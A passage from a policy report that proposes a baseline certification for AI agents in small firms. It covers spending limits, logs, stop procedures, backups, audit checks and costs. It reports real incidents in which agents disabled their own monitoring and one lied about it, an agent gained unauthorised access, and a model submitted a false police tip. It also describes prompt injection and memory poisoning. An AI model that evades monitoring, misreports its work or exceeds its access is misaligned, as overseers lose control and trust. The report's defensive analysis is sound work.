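Small firms can already get most of what they need from ordinary business banking. Card providers sell businesses virtual cards (card numbers without a physical card) for staff expenses. These usually have a maximum per purchase and per month, and some providers can restrict a card to a particular merchant or type of merchant. An agent that buys stationery could have a card with a limit of £50 per purchase and £200 per month.

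Many suppliers expect a bank transfer, though, and a bank may not offer a weekly limit for an individual login. In that case, the firm could open a second account with no overdraft and have a person move £500 into it each week. The agent could spend only the balance of that account and would have no access to the main one.

If the agent can pay only accounts that a person has saved, it can't pay an invoice that lists a thief's bank details. It could still make a wrong payment to a regular supplier, but the firm is much more likely to get that money back. Only a person should be able to add a payee or change a payee's bank details, because otherwise a convincing email could lead the agent to save a thief's account.

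### Payment protocols for agents

Technology companies are developing protocols (shared technical rules) for payments by agents. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes several, including ACP, which handles purchases at online checkouts. ACP gives the agent a payment token that works only for a set amount, currency, merchant and checkout session, and then expires, like a virtual card for a single purchase.

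Google's AP2 focuses on proof, recording the user's authorization in a signed digital document called a mandate. According to *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), AP2 ties each payment mandate to a checkout that the merchant has signed, so verification fails if someone applies the mandate to a different checkout. This would help settle disputes about what the user had authorized.

A third protocol, x402, builds payment into an ordinary web request and uses stablecoins, which are digital currencies that track the value of a conventional currency. It suits very small payments for data or software services. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives the example of a $0.31 card payment, where a fixed $0.30 fee would take nearly the whole amount.

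None of these protocols is ready to be a baseline requirement. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) found that AP2's specification did not enforce restrictions on who can be paid, one of the protections a small firm most needs. In April 2026, *APEX* (2026) noted that most available tools still centred on cryptocurrency. The protocols are also mainly for online checkouts and paid web services, whereas the twelve-person firm pays invoices. The firm could benefit from ACP or AP2 if its agent's supplier and the shops it buys from both supported them, but it can set up a card limit or a second bank account this week.

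### What a spending limit leaves out

An agent can cost a firm money without making a payment. It might promise a customer a 40% discount or a delivery date the firm can't meet, or order goods on credit, with the invoice arriving weeks later. It might email one customer's prices to another. A low card limit prevents none of this, so outgoing messages and commitments still need approval.

Small errors can also stay below a limit indefinitely. Suppose the firm sets a weekly limit of £2,000, and each week the agent pays 25 regular bills that should come to £1,750. If it overpays each by £8, the total is £1,950 and the bank doesn't block any of the payments. Over a year the firm loses £10,400. Approval is unlikely to help much, because few people would notice an extra £8 on a familiar bill. Somebody, or ordinary accounting software, has to compare payments with orders from time to time.

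### Do approvals and limits defeat the purpose?

An owner who bought an agent to get rid of a chore may reasonably object to answering its questions all day. Interruptions also slow work down. Anthropic reports that business customers who use automated review complete about 25% more code changes, although the most productive teams may have adopted it first.

This is a good argument against requiring approval for every action, which also protects the firm poorly. It is a much weaker argument against hard limits, because a limit interrupts nobody until the agent reaches it. With the £2,000 weekly limit, the agent can pay the 25 regular bills unattended while a person approves the week's other 15 invoices, which takes 15 minutes at a minute each. The agent then makes most of the firm's payments, and the limit caps how much the firm can lose in a week.

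Experienced users of Claude Code have moved towards a similar arrangement. Anthropic found that new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. But they are often at their screens while the agent works, and the invoice agent also runs on Sundays, so the firm needs a limit that doesn't depend on anyone watching.

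The objection to requiring approval is strongest for agents that write to customers, because a spending cap can't replace approval there and a customer who writes at midnight has to wait until morning for a reply. The firm can avoid some of this delay by approving fixed wording in advance. The agent could then use a template it can't edit to confirm at any hour that an order has arrived, and save every other reply as a draft.

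## What records, stop controls and backups are needed?

Access limits, approvals and spending caps won't prevent every mistake. The twelve-person firm's agent can still pay a regular supplier twice or overwrite the wrong customer's address. The harm depends on how soon someone notices, how quickly they can stop the agent, and whether they can correct the mistake.

### What goes in an action log

An action log records what an agent did, when, with which access and on whose instruction. It won't stop an agent from paying a false invoice, but the firm can use it afterwards to find the payment, look for others with the same cause, and establish who approved it, if anyone did. Without a log, the office manager has a bank statement with 40 payments on it and no way to tell why the agent made them.

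Eight fields are probably enough. An entry for one of the invoice agent's payments might look like this:

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Thursday, November 12, 2026, 14:32 |
| Agent and login | Invoice agent, using its own account at the bank |
| Instruction | The office manager's standing instruction to pay matched invoices; triggered by an email that arrived at 14:29 |
| Action | Payment |
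| What it affected | Example Paper Ltd (saved payee), invoice 20871, order 1164 |
| Amount or change | £184.00 |
| Approval | None required below £500 |
| Result | Accepted, with the bank's reference number |

When the agent edits a record, the "change" field should hold both the old value and the new one, so that someone can reverse the edit by hand. The "instruction" field matters most after a prompt injection, because someone can use it to find the email that contained the planted text.

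The firm doesn't have to build its own system for keeping these records. If the agent has its own account, the bank, the accounting software and the email system already record most of what it does under that account. The agent's supplier usually has to provide the records of the instruction and the approval. All these records can stay in separate files as long as someone can match the entries by time and reference number.

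The log should leave out the model's reasoning and the full text of everything it reads, because nobody in a small office would read these records. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that organizations monitor an agent's internal reasoning too, but it warns that such logs grow very large and are often repetitive and loosely structured.

### Why the agent must not control the log

In one scenario in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, an agent installs software updates and can write to almost any file. A malicious employee asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The guidance recommends denying agents write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them.

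Something similar has happened without a malicious employee. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents weakened the systems that monitor them during routine coding work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent, told not to send messages during a search of chat history, treated this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team. Another removed a monitor to make a program match the example it was copying, then told the user that it hadn't. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

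OpenAI has not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tending to evade monitoring. A small firm doesn't need to know which, because in both cases the agent could change the monitor. An invoice agent with ordinary user rights can't change the bank's records, but it can change a log in a shared folder it has permission to edit or a spreadsheet it fills in itself.

The false denial is also a reason not to rely on an agent's own account of its work. SaaStr's agent gave a false account too. An agent's account may also be wrong by mistake, since the agent can request an action without learning what the other system did. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends checking agents' reports against system logs. For the twelve-person firm, this means trusting the bank statement over the agent's summary if they differ.

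### How long to keep it

British data protection law requires a firm to keep personal data, including any in its logs, no longer than it needs to. The law sets no fixed period, but the firm must be able to justify the one it chooses. The EU's AI Act generally requires organizations that use a high-risk AI system to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. An agent that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but one that pays invoices is unlikely to. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, so a firm that falls under the Act should check the date now in force.

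Twelve months seems a sensible default period for keeping logs under the baseline. It matches the life of a yearly certificate, and six months can be too short. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a case from January 2026 in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to another organization's system during a test. Anthropic identified the transcripts of the incident only in August, by which time a firm that kept logs for six months would have deleted them.

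The firm can reduce the privacy risk by logging an invoice number instead of the invoice, and by limiting who can open the log. It should also tell staff that the log records their instructions to the agent. It should keep entries about an incident until it has resolved the incident. The firm has to keep invoices and payment records longer, because British companies must generally keep accounting records for six years.

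### A false tip that took 81 days to report

Records are of little use if nobody reviews them, and even Anthropic has found reviewing them difficult. On July 18, 2026, its Claude Haiku 4.5 model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form, stating that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

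Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police nine days after that, on October 7. The police had not known about it. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. They called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That seems right, but Anthropic was lucky that the site's software treated the tip as spam.

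The number of records is part of the difficulty. When Anthropic first looked for break-ins by its models, it searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set it hadn't realized it should include. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found no further cases as serious as the four already known.

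A small firm has a much easier job. Its invoice agent makes about 40 payments a week, and a person could read the whole list in a few minutes. The more likely problem is that nobody is assigned to read it.

### What a firm without security staff can review

Official advice mostly assumes more staff than small organizations have. For example, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends monitoring live agents in real time. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) points out that smaller firms often have no round-the-clock security monitoring.

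A weekly check of about 15 minutes is more realistic. The agent's named owner, or preferably someone who doesn't approve its payments, would:

1. Compare the agent's payments with the bank statement, and open five that nobody approved, alongside their invoices and orders.
2. Read every deletion, failed action and refused action.
3. Look through the recipients of outgoing messages for unfamiliar names.
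4. Confirm that limits, permissions and connectors are the same as last week.
5. Write down the date, their name and anything odd.

Refused actions deserve attention even though they did no harm, because they may be the first sign of a planted instruction or an agent trying to get around a limit. The Australian Signals Directorate also prioritizes them for review.

A weekly sample of five payments is small, but it catches repeated errors well. Suppose the agent makes 25 payments a week without approval. If it overpays every one by £8, the reviewer will find the error in the first week by comparing amounts with orders. If only one payment a week is wrong, the chance of catching it is one in five each week, or about two in three over five weeks. The reviewer would probably miss a single wrong payment in a year, and the firm would have to rely on a supplier or customer to complain.

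A few automatic alerts can cover the days between checks:

- a payment to a new payee, or a change to a payee's bank details
- a spending limit that someone has raised or the agent has reached
- a new connector, key or permission
- an unusually large number of deletions, downloads or new recipients
- a working day with no log entries at all

The last one would catch a log that has stopped working, whether it failed or somebody switched it off. Alerts should go to a person's phone or private mailbox. If they arrive in the shared mailbox that the agent sorts, the agent may file them before anyone sees them.

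Suppliers are starting to do some monitoring. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page for developers, describes a service that reviews agents' reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation that looks wrong. It covers only some ways of connecting to OpenAI's models, and for some of those it only sends alerts. Because the review runs alongside the agent's work, a harmful action may be complete before the service flags it. OpenAI warns that the service can miss problems and that its alerts are not a complete audit history. The alerts go to whoever built the product, so a small firm that rents it may never receive them and should ask its supplier whether they get passed on.

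### How to stop an agent

Typing "stop" is not a stop procedure, because an agent may carry on regardless. The firm needs a one-page sheet that two people can follow without the agent's cooperation, including at a weekend:

1. Suspend the agent's account and revoke every key and connection on its line in the list of agents. Changing the password alone may leave existing connections working.
2. Switch off scheduled jobs and any rules in other software that start the agent.
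3. Cancel whatever is waiting: future-dated payments, queued emails and orders that suppliers haven't shipped.
4. Save the logs, and note the time.
5. Check after ten minutes that no new entries have appeared.

When stopping an agent, firms are most likely to forget scheduled jobs and pending actions. A payment the agent scheduled on Friday for Monday will still go out, even if the firm revoked the agent's login on Saturday. A supplier's stop button doesn't solve this either. OpenAI states that stopping a request does not undo earlier actions, and that a "paused" flag on an alert does not confirm that the work has stopped.

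Stopping an agent halfway through a job can cause trouble. For example, it may have marked ten invoices as paid but paid only six. Somebody has to compare the last hour of the log with the bank records and the accounts before restarting anything. Many agents also remember past work, and the Cyber Readiness Institute warns that attackers can plant false information in that memory. It suggests asking suppliers how to erase the memory. If the firm restarts the agent without erasing it, the same fault may return.

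The firm should rehearse stopping the agent once a year, with someone other than the person who set it up. They start a harmless scheduled task, such as saving a draft every minute, then follow the sheet and time how long the drafts keep coming. The firm can use that time to estimate the cost of a real fault. If an agent sends six wrong £200 payments an hour, for example, taking 40 minutes to stop it costs the firm another £800. The rehearsal will also show whether anyone can suspend the account when the person who usually does so is away.

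### Backups the agent can't reach

Of these measures, only a backup can restore deleted records. It has to survive whatever destroyed the originals, which the copies at PocketOS did not.

A small firm should keep its backup under a separate login that the agent doesn't have and can't find in any file it can open, preferably with a different supplier. A synchronized folder doesn't count as a backup, because it copies deletions too. A recycle bin helps with small mistakes, but an agent may have permission to empty it.

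The firm also needs backups from several dates. If an agent has been putting wrong addresses into customer records for three weeks, last night's backup contains them too. Keeping daily backups for a month and monthly backups for a year would cover most such cases. Old backups also hold personal data, so the firm should eventually delete them.

An untested backup may be incomplete, months out of date, or locked with a password that nobody has. Twice a year, someone should restore the customer list and a month of accounts to a spare location, compare the number of records with the live system, open ten of them and note how long the restore took. A restore that takes ten days would be too slow for many small and medium-sized firms. Koch cites a survey by ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, in which 90% of such firms expected a cyber security problem to affect their business seriously within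 a week of happening, though these were opinions, not measured losses.

The Cyber Readiness Institute recommends ten steps to small businesses. One is to update the firm's incident plan, but none covers backups or how to stop an agent. This is probably the biggest gap in otherwise practical advice. Backups can't undo everything an agent does, such as sending an email or making a payment.

### Whom to tell

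After a wrong payment, the firm should call its bank at once, because the chance of recovering the money falls quickly. After a deletion, it should call the company that hosts the data, which may hold copies the customer can't see. An insurer may refuse a claim that the firm reports late.

The firm should also tell anyone its agent has affected outside the firm, even if they haven't noticed, because they can't look for a problem they don't know about. This was true of the Philadelphia police and the false tip, and it is true of a customer whose booking the agent has cancelled or whose prices it has sent to a competitor.

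In Britain, a firm must report a personal data breach to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk to people is high, the firm must tell them too. An agent can cause a breach without any attacker being involved, for example by emailing one employee's payslip to another or permanently deleting patients' records by mistake. Other countries have different deadlines, so the stop sheet should list the local regulator alongside the numbers for the bank, supplier and insurer.

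A certification scheme could also ask for a short confidential report on each incident, covering what the agent did, what it cost, when someone noticed and which control failed. Over time, these reports would provide some of the incident counts that nobody has now. Firms will hide incidents if reporting them puts their certificates at risk, so the scheme's operator should penalize firms for concealing incidents or leaving faults uncorrected, not for the incidents themselves.

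### What belongs in the baseline

Continuous expert monitoring is too much to require of a small organization. A week has 168 hours, so covering it with staff who work 37.5 hours each takes at least five people, before holidays. A firm could buy the service from a managed service provider, but an outside analyst wouldn't know which of the firm's invoices were genuine.

| Measure | In the baseline? | Reason |
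|---|---|---|
| Action log that the agent can't change, kept for 12 months | Yes | Existing systems record most of it; the other measures depend on it |
| Weekly check by a named person | Yes | Takes about 15 minutes and needs no security expertise |
| Automatic alerts | Yes, where the products offer them | The firm sets them once, but not every product has them |
| One-page stop procedure, rehearsed yearly | Yes | Works without the agent's cooperation |
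| Separate backup, with a restore test twice a year | Yes | Nothing else reliably brings back deleted records |
| Contact list and incident reports to the scheme | Yes | Costs almost nothing |
| Logs of the model's reasoning | No | Too long to read, and often unavailable to the customer |
| Continuous expert monitoring | No | Costs far more than a small firm can justify |
| Returning the agent to an earlier version of its model | No | Usually in the supplier's hands |

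The weekly check is the easiest of these to fake, since someone could write all 52 entries the night before renewal. The restore test is much harder to fake because an assessor can ask the firm to restore a file on the spot.

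## How could an assessor check a small firm, and what would it cost?

An assessor with an hour or two for each firm should spend it on evidence that is hard to fake, such as the firm restoring a file from backup on the spot. The access limits, approvals, spending caps, logs and backups discussed so far fit into a checklist of ten items that an assessor could check this way. The checklist is illustrative. No standards body has adopted it, and nobody has tried it on real firms.

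### Ask what each agent can do

The items that apply to an agent should depend on what it can do, as in CyberSmart's proposal. For each tool that uses AI, the form would begin with six yes-or-no questions:

- Can it act in any other system?
- Does it read text from outsiders and also see private data?
- Can it write to outsiders, commit the firm to anything, delete permanently, or change somebody else's booking or order?
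- Can it spend the firm's money, or does its supplier charge by use?
- Can it change or delete records?
- Does it write or change software?

If the answer to the first question is no, the firm can leave the tool out.

| Question | Applies to | Evidence accepted | Sign of false compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the firm list every agent, with a named owner, its logins, and what it can read and change? | Every agent | The list, and the page of connected applications from each main system | The page shows an agent that is not on the list |
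| 2. Does each agent have its own account, with only the access its task requires? | Every agent | Exported list of users and roles; a failed attempt to open the payroll folder from the agent's account | The agent's actions appear in the log under a manager's name |
| 3. Has the firm removed unused keys and unapproved connectors? | Every agent | Exported lists of active keys and connectors | Something used a key yesterday that no listed agent holds |
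| 4. Does a setting outside the agent limit what a planted instruction could make it do? | Agents that read outsiders' text and see private data | The exported setting; a blocked attempt from the agent's account | The only evidence is a written instruction to the agent |
| 5. Must a person approve serious actions first? | Agents that can pay, write to outsiders, commit the firm, delete permanently or change other people's bookings | The approval rule; a log sample of 20 approvals | Someone approved all 20 within a minute |
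| 6. Does a hard limit cap what the agent can spend and what it costs to run? | Agents that can spend money or that run on a metered service | The exported limit; a refused payment just above it | The screenshot shows an alert, or automatic refills are on |
| 7. Does the firm keep a log the agent can't change, and does a named person check it weekly? | Every agent | The log for a week the assessor picks, next to the bank statement; the record of checks | The file's history shows three months of checks entered in one afternoon |
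| 8. Can two people stop the agent without its cooperation? | Every agent | A demonstrated stop, with the time it took | The person closes the chat window, and a scheduled job runs anyway |
| 9. Can the firm restore records from a backup the agent can't reach? | Agents that can change or delete records | A file the assessor names, restored during the call | The "backup" is a synchronized folder |
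| 10. Are live data and logins out of reach while the agent works on software? | Agents that write or change software | The database that the agent's login opens | The "test" database holds real customers |

Some faults should mean automatic failure, as they do in Cyber Essentials. The obvious candidates are letting an agent spend money without a hard limit, letting it change its own limits or log, and letting it delete the only backup.

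### Test the barrier, not the model

Cyber Essentials Plus is a good precedent for checking a control cheaply. According to one provider's *Service Definition Cyber Essentials* (2026), the assessor downloads harmless files containing a virus signature onto a sample of the firm's devices. If the antivirus software is working, it reacts to them.

To check an agent, someone at the firm could log in with the agent's account while the assessor watches by video, then try to pay £501, email an outside address or delete a test record. If the bank refuses the payment, it will refuse the same payment from the agent. Sending the agent an email with a planted instruction would be a weaker test, because an agent that ignores one such email may obey the next.

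Testing an agent's judgement thoroughly is also difficult. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) compared four ways of automatically generating test scenarios for agents in finance, insurance and healthcare. The best method's scenarios covered an average of 48% of the legal requirements on the paper's checklist. The four methods caught between 40% and 57% of the faults planted in test agents. A small office's agent has fewer rules to follow, but nobody could do even this much testing for a few hundred pounds.

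### Three agents in a twelve-person firm

Suppose the twelve-person firm now uses three AI products. The email assistant sorts a shared mailbox and saves drafts, and the firm has already narrowed the assistant's access. The bookkeeping agent matches invoices to orders and pays suppliers. The website chatbot answers customers, looks up their orders and moves delivery dates. Its supplier calls it a chatbot, but it counts as an agent for the certificate because it changes records in the order system.

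Seven of the ten items apply to the email assistant, and nine apply to each of the other two. Item 10 doesn't apply to any of the three because none of them writes software.

| Item | Email assistant | Bookkeeping agent | Website chatbot | What the firm changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List | Pass | Pass | Fail: not on the list | Adds it, with the sales manager as owner |
| 2. Account and access | Pass | Fail: has an administrator role | Pass | Gives it an ordinary role |
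| 3. Keys and connectors | Pass | Fail: a key remains from an old trial | Pass | Deletes the key |
| 4. Planted instructions | Pass | Pass: the bank pays only saved payees | Fail: can search every order | Has the order system show one order at a time, after the customer gives its number and postcode |
| 5. Approval | Not needed: can't send | Pass | Fail: writes its own replies | Limits it to approved answers |
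| 6. Hard limits | Not needed: flat fee | Fail: has an alert instead of a limit | Fail: refills automatically | Opens a separate bank account with £2,000 a week; turns off refills |
| 7. Log and weekly check | Fail | Fail | Fail | Starts checking every week |
| 8. Stop | Pass | Fail: a scheduled payment still goes out | Pass | Adds a step to cancel scheduled payments |
| 9. Backup | Pass | Fail: its login can delete the backups | Pass | Keeps a daily copy with another supplier |

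The firm lied only about the weekly checks. The director thought the £2,000 figure in the banking app was a limit, and the bookkeeping agent's installation guide suggested the administrator role. The office manager left the chatbot off the list because it came with the website.

The firm can fix most of this in a day or two, but it will probably resent the change to the chatbot. The chatbot can now show only answers that a person has approved, such as opening hours and the returns policy, and it passes everything else to staff. This makes it less helpful but stops it from promising a 40% discount. A more lenient scheme could let it write freely about public information and display a notice that only staff can agree prices. The firm would then rely on the model to keep to public information and on customers to read the notice.

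Missing weekly checks take the longest to correct, because the firm has to carry out real checks for four weeks. Under Cyber Essentials, a firm that fails has two working days to correct its answers, and Pye Tait Consulting recommended a longer period after users complained. Six weeks would be more realistic for agents.

### Four ways to check, and their prices

The bookkeeping agent's missing limit is a useful test of assessment methods, because the director sincerely believed that the limit existed.

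A self-declaration would miss it. The British government had a similar problem with its own departments. In April 2023 it launched GovAssure to assess their critical systems, and reviews of 58 systems in 2024 found significant gaps. The National Audit Office concluded that the government's resilience was lower than it had estimated. Computer Weekly's *UK government under-prepared for catastrophic cyber attack, hears PAC* reports that Vincent Devine, the government's chief security officer, told MPs, "We were probably unrealistic in relying upon self-assessment." Those departments had far more complicated systems than a small office, but they also had security staff.

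An assessor verifying a self-assessment would also miss the fault if the form asked only whether a limit existed, but would have a good chance of noticing it if the firm had to attach the setting. Asking for a specific setting also leaves less room for the arguments over wording that some applicants raise. One certification body told Pye Tait that it repeatedly had to stop "attempts to evade the rules", with only its own interpretation to set against the applicant's.

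Software could check perhaps half the checklist automatically. A program with read-only access would compare the agent's roles, keys and limits with the checklist every night and detect any limit that had been raised. This would work only where the bank or supplier lets other software read those settings, and the program couldn't check whether the director opens invoices before approving them. It would also need a key to each of the firm's systems, which a thief could steal. There is no established price for such checks, but Forensic Control's *How much does Cyber Essentials cost?* (2026) lists a year of continuous vulnerability scanning as part of the price of every Plus audit, which suggests that automated checks can be cheap once built.

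A technical audit is the most reliable check, because the assessor would see if the bank accepted a payment it should have refused. URM's *How much does a Cyber Essentials Plus assessment cost?* gives a starting price of £1,250 plus VAT for a small, simple organization, and Forensic Control charges £1,600 for 10 to 49 users.

Firms can still cheat in an audit. IASME found that a few organizations failed the update test in a Plus audit, updated only the devices in the assessor's sample, and then passed. Since April 2026, the retest has included a new random sample, and a firm that fails again also loses its basic certificate. Firms also can't change their questionnaire answers once the Plus audit has begun. An agent scheme should copy both rules. In a firm with three agents, the assessor can check all three instead of sampling, but should choose which week of the log to read and which file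 to restore.

| Method | Would it catch the missing limit? | Overall reliability | Cost for a firm of twelve, before VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | No | Low | Staff time |
| Verified self-assessment | Probably, if the firm must attach the setting | Moderate | £440 (the current Cyber Essentials fee) |
| Automated checks of settings | Yes, if the software can read the setting | High for settings, none for people's habits | £100 a year (assumption) |
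| Technical audit | Yes | High on the day | £1,250 to £1,600 on top of the basic certificate (URM and Forensic Control) |

A sensible scheme would require a verified self-assessment with exported settings from every firm, plus a one-hour video demonstration from firms whose agents can make payments, delete data or write to outsiders. The price of the Plus audit suggests roughly what that hour would cost. Forensic Control charges £1,600, of which £220 goes to IASME, according to IASME's schedule of charges, leaving £1,380. Net Sec Group, another certification body, estimates that the assessment day takes four to six hours. That works out at £230 to £345 an hour, although the fee also covers preparation, reporting and scanning.

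At those rates, the questionnaire and the demonstration would cost the firm about £670 to £785. Rechecking one firm in five for an hour each year would add £46 to £69 to every certificate. The total would be roughly £720 to £850 if an agent scheme had the same overheads as Cyber Essentials, but a new scheme with few applicants might have higher ones.

A small firm could also save money by having a full audit only every third year. ICAEW describes a separate IASME standard, Cyber Assurance, that combines a yearly self-assessment with an audit every three years. At the Plus prices above, the audit would average about £420 to £530 a year. But a small firm could easily replace all its agents between audits, so the yearly hour looks like better value.

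### The fee is the smaller part of the cost

Applicants for Cyber Essentials spend far more than the fee. Pye Tait asked current and former users for the total cost of becoming certified, including staff time, consultants and new equipment. The average was £4,741 for organizations with 10 to 49 staff and £1,894 for smaller ones. A few expensive cases probably raise these averages, since the most common answer across organizations of all sizes was £1,000. Organizations with 10 to 49 staff spent an average of six working days preparing for each renewal.

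An agent certificate should take less work than one that covers every laptop, phone and router, because the firm has only three agents to check. But some controls take time all year. A 15-minute weekly check adds up to 13 hours a year, and so does approving 15 invoices a week at a minute each. A careful firm would do both without a certificate, so it's debatable whether to count those hours as part of the work of certification.

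### When would it pay for itself?

Suppose the certificate costs a firm £1,000 a year, which would cover an £800 assessment and one staff day at £200. Suppose also that an incident with an agent costs £20,000 on average and that the certificate prevents half of them. All of these figures are assumptions. The certificate then pays for itself if

yearly chance of an incident × 50% × £20,000 is more than £1,000,

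which means a yearly chance above 10%. The sum comes out the same if the certificate halves the cost of each incident instead of the number of incidents, and a hard limit on spending is more likely to reduce the cost.

| Assumptions | Yearly chance of an incident at which the certificate breaks even |
|---|---|
| £1,000 a year; incidents cost £20,000; half prevented | 10% |
| The same, but preparation takes six staff days, so the yearly cost is £2,000 | 20% |
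| The same as the first row, but the certificate prevents only a fifth of incidents | 25% |
| The same as the first row, but incidents cost £4,000 | 50% |
| The same as the first row, but incidents cost £195,000 | 1% |

The last two rows use figures from cyber security. In DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the median business that had identified a breach or attack put the cost of its most disruptive one at £0. Among businesses with fewer than 50 staff, about one in twenty put it above £4,000. But Computer Weekly (2026) cites other government research that put the average cost of an incident at £195,000.

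The break-even calculation needs an average loss because a few very large losses can outweigh all the small ones, but those large losses also make the average hard to measure. *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) reported an average cost of £3,550 for businesses, excluding those with no costs. DSIT stopped publishing averages the next year, partly because a handful of organizations could account for most of the total. The £195,000 figure is about 55 times the £3,550 average, probably because the two studies count very different events as incidents.

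Fraud that follows a cyber breach is perhaps the nearest equivalent to an agent paying a false invoice. About 3% of British businesses suffer it in a year, according to DSIT, and the costliest tenth of cases each cost around £12,000 or more. At that rate, the average incident would have to cost about £67,000 for a £1,000 certificate to break even. If agents' mistakes are about as rare and as cheap as this fraud, the certificate will cost more than the losses it prevents.

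Agents may well be riskier than that, since one with no limit could pay out £72,000 over a weekend. But a firm can remove most of that risk in an afternoon by opening a second bank account, without buying a certificate. The certificate is worth £1,000 only if it leads firms to take precautions they would otherwise have put off, or if it benefits someone else. The firm's calculation leaves out the loss to a customer whose booking the chatbot cancels, for example, but a government deciding whether to subsidize the scheme should include it.

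### When the agent changes during the year

A firm that passes an assessment in January may have a different model, an updated connector and a higher payment limit by December.

The strictest approach is to void the certificate after any change. Tuan and Sanyal propose a certificate with an expiry date, tied to specific versions of the agent's code, its model and the rules behind its tests. Agents with more autonomy would have to pass more tests at a higher pass mark. They present these as design requirements and did not test them.

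This could suit a bank that builds its own agents. But a firm that rents three agents can't see their code, and its suppliers may not announce every update. If each supplier changed its model four times a year, the firm's certificate would become void once a month on average. IASME pays an assessor's company £195 to mark a small firm's answers. At that rate, the repeat assessments would cost over £2,300 a year.

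Most of the checklist covers settings outside the model, so a change of model alone shouldn't require reassessment, although the firm should repeat its own test of each block, in case the update also changed the agent's permissions. The firm should have to report:

- a new agent that can pay, delete or write to outsiders
- an existing agent that gains one of those abilities
- a hard limit that rises above the figure on the certificate
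- a change of supplier, or a product that loses a setting the certificate relies on

The firm would send new evidence for the affected items only. If an assessor took half an hour to review it, the review would cost £115 to £173 at the rates implied by Plus audits. For a new assistant that only saves drafts, the self-assessment that CyberSmart suggests would be enough.

Random spot checks could catch changes that firms don't report. The assessor could give a day's notice, then ask the firm to share its screen and demonstrate two items. If the scheme checks one firm in five each year, a firm that raises its limit a month after certifying and leaves it there has only about an 18% chance of a check before the certificate expires. The penalty therefore has to be serious, such as suspending the certificate where customers can see it.

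Six-month certificates would reduce the problem, since the average one in circulation would be three months old instead of six, but the firm would pay twice as much in fees and prepare for two renewals a year. Users of Cyber Essentials already find yearly renewal a burden, and Pye Tait suggested exploring a three-year certificate with annual audits. A twelve-month certificate, with random checks and reports of major changes, seems a reasonable compromise. If suppliers eventually let software read most of the settings, nightly checks would be better than any of these options.

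### A pilot that could measure the effect

A new scheme could avoid the selection effect that makes DSIT's evaluation of Cyber Essentials hard to interpret. Nobody has an agent certificate yet, so the operator can still choose at random which firms get one first. Pye Tait considered surveying firms before and after Cyber Essentials certification, but recommended a comparison group as the quicker option because the scheme had already run for years.

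The operator would recruit firms that use agents and want the certificate, then randomly split them into two equal groups. The first group would certify immediately. The second would certify a year later and get the official guidance while it waited. Since every firm eventually gets a certificate, recruiting should be easier than for a trial in which half the firms get nothing. If a managed service provider looks after several of the firms, those firms should all go into the same group, because the provider would probably copy good settings from one client to another.

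The researchers should publish their definition of an incident before the draw. It could be an event in which an agent causes a loss of at least £500, destroys records that the firm can't restore within a day, or harms an outsider whom the firm has to compensate. Certified firms will probably notice more small mistakes, so at the end of the year an accountant who doesn't know which group each firm is in could examine a sample of payments from every firm.

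The number of firms needed depends mainly on how rare incidents are. These estimates use the standard formula for comparing two percentages, with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Incidents per 100 firms a year without the certificate | With it | Firms needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | About 430 |
| 10 | 8 | About 3,200 |
| 3 | 1.5 | About 1,530 |
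| 1 | 0.5 | About 4,700 |

Pye Tait recommended at least 400 to 500 survey responses per group for an evaluation of Cyber Essentials, and a budget of at least £120,000. That many firms would be enough here only if incidents were common and the certificate halved them. Some firms will drop out before they certify, but the researchers should still count them in their original group, because the firms that finish are probably more careful. If a fifth of the first group never certified, a 50% reduction would look like 40%, and the trial would need about 720 firms per group instead of 430. Certifying all 1,440 firms at £440 each would cost about £630,000 before research costs.

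Finding enough firms for the trial might also be hard. DSIT's figures imply that Britain has about 1.4 million businesses. If only 1% of them still used agents, as in 2025, there would be about 14,000 such firms, and the trial would need a tenth of them.

A smaller trial should therefore come first, measuring controls instead of incidents. Six months after the draw, assessors would visit firms in both groups without warning, try a payment above the limit, ask the firm to restore a file, and time how long it takes to stop the agent. Many firms will fail these tests, so a much smaller sample will be enough to show differences. If 40% of uncertified firms and 60% of certified ones passed, the trial would need about 95 firms per group to detect the difference. It couldn't show that certificates prevent losses. But if certified firms' controls were no better after six months, there would be little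 reason to spend £630,000 on finding out whether they had fewer incidents.

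## Who should hold the certificate, and why would they apply?

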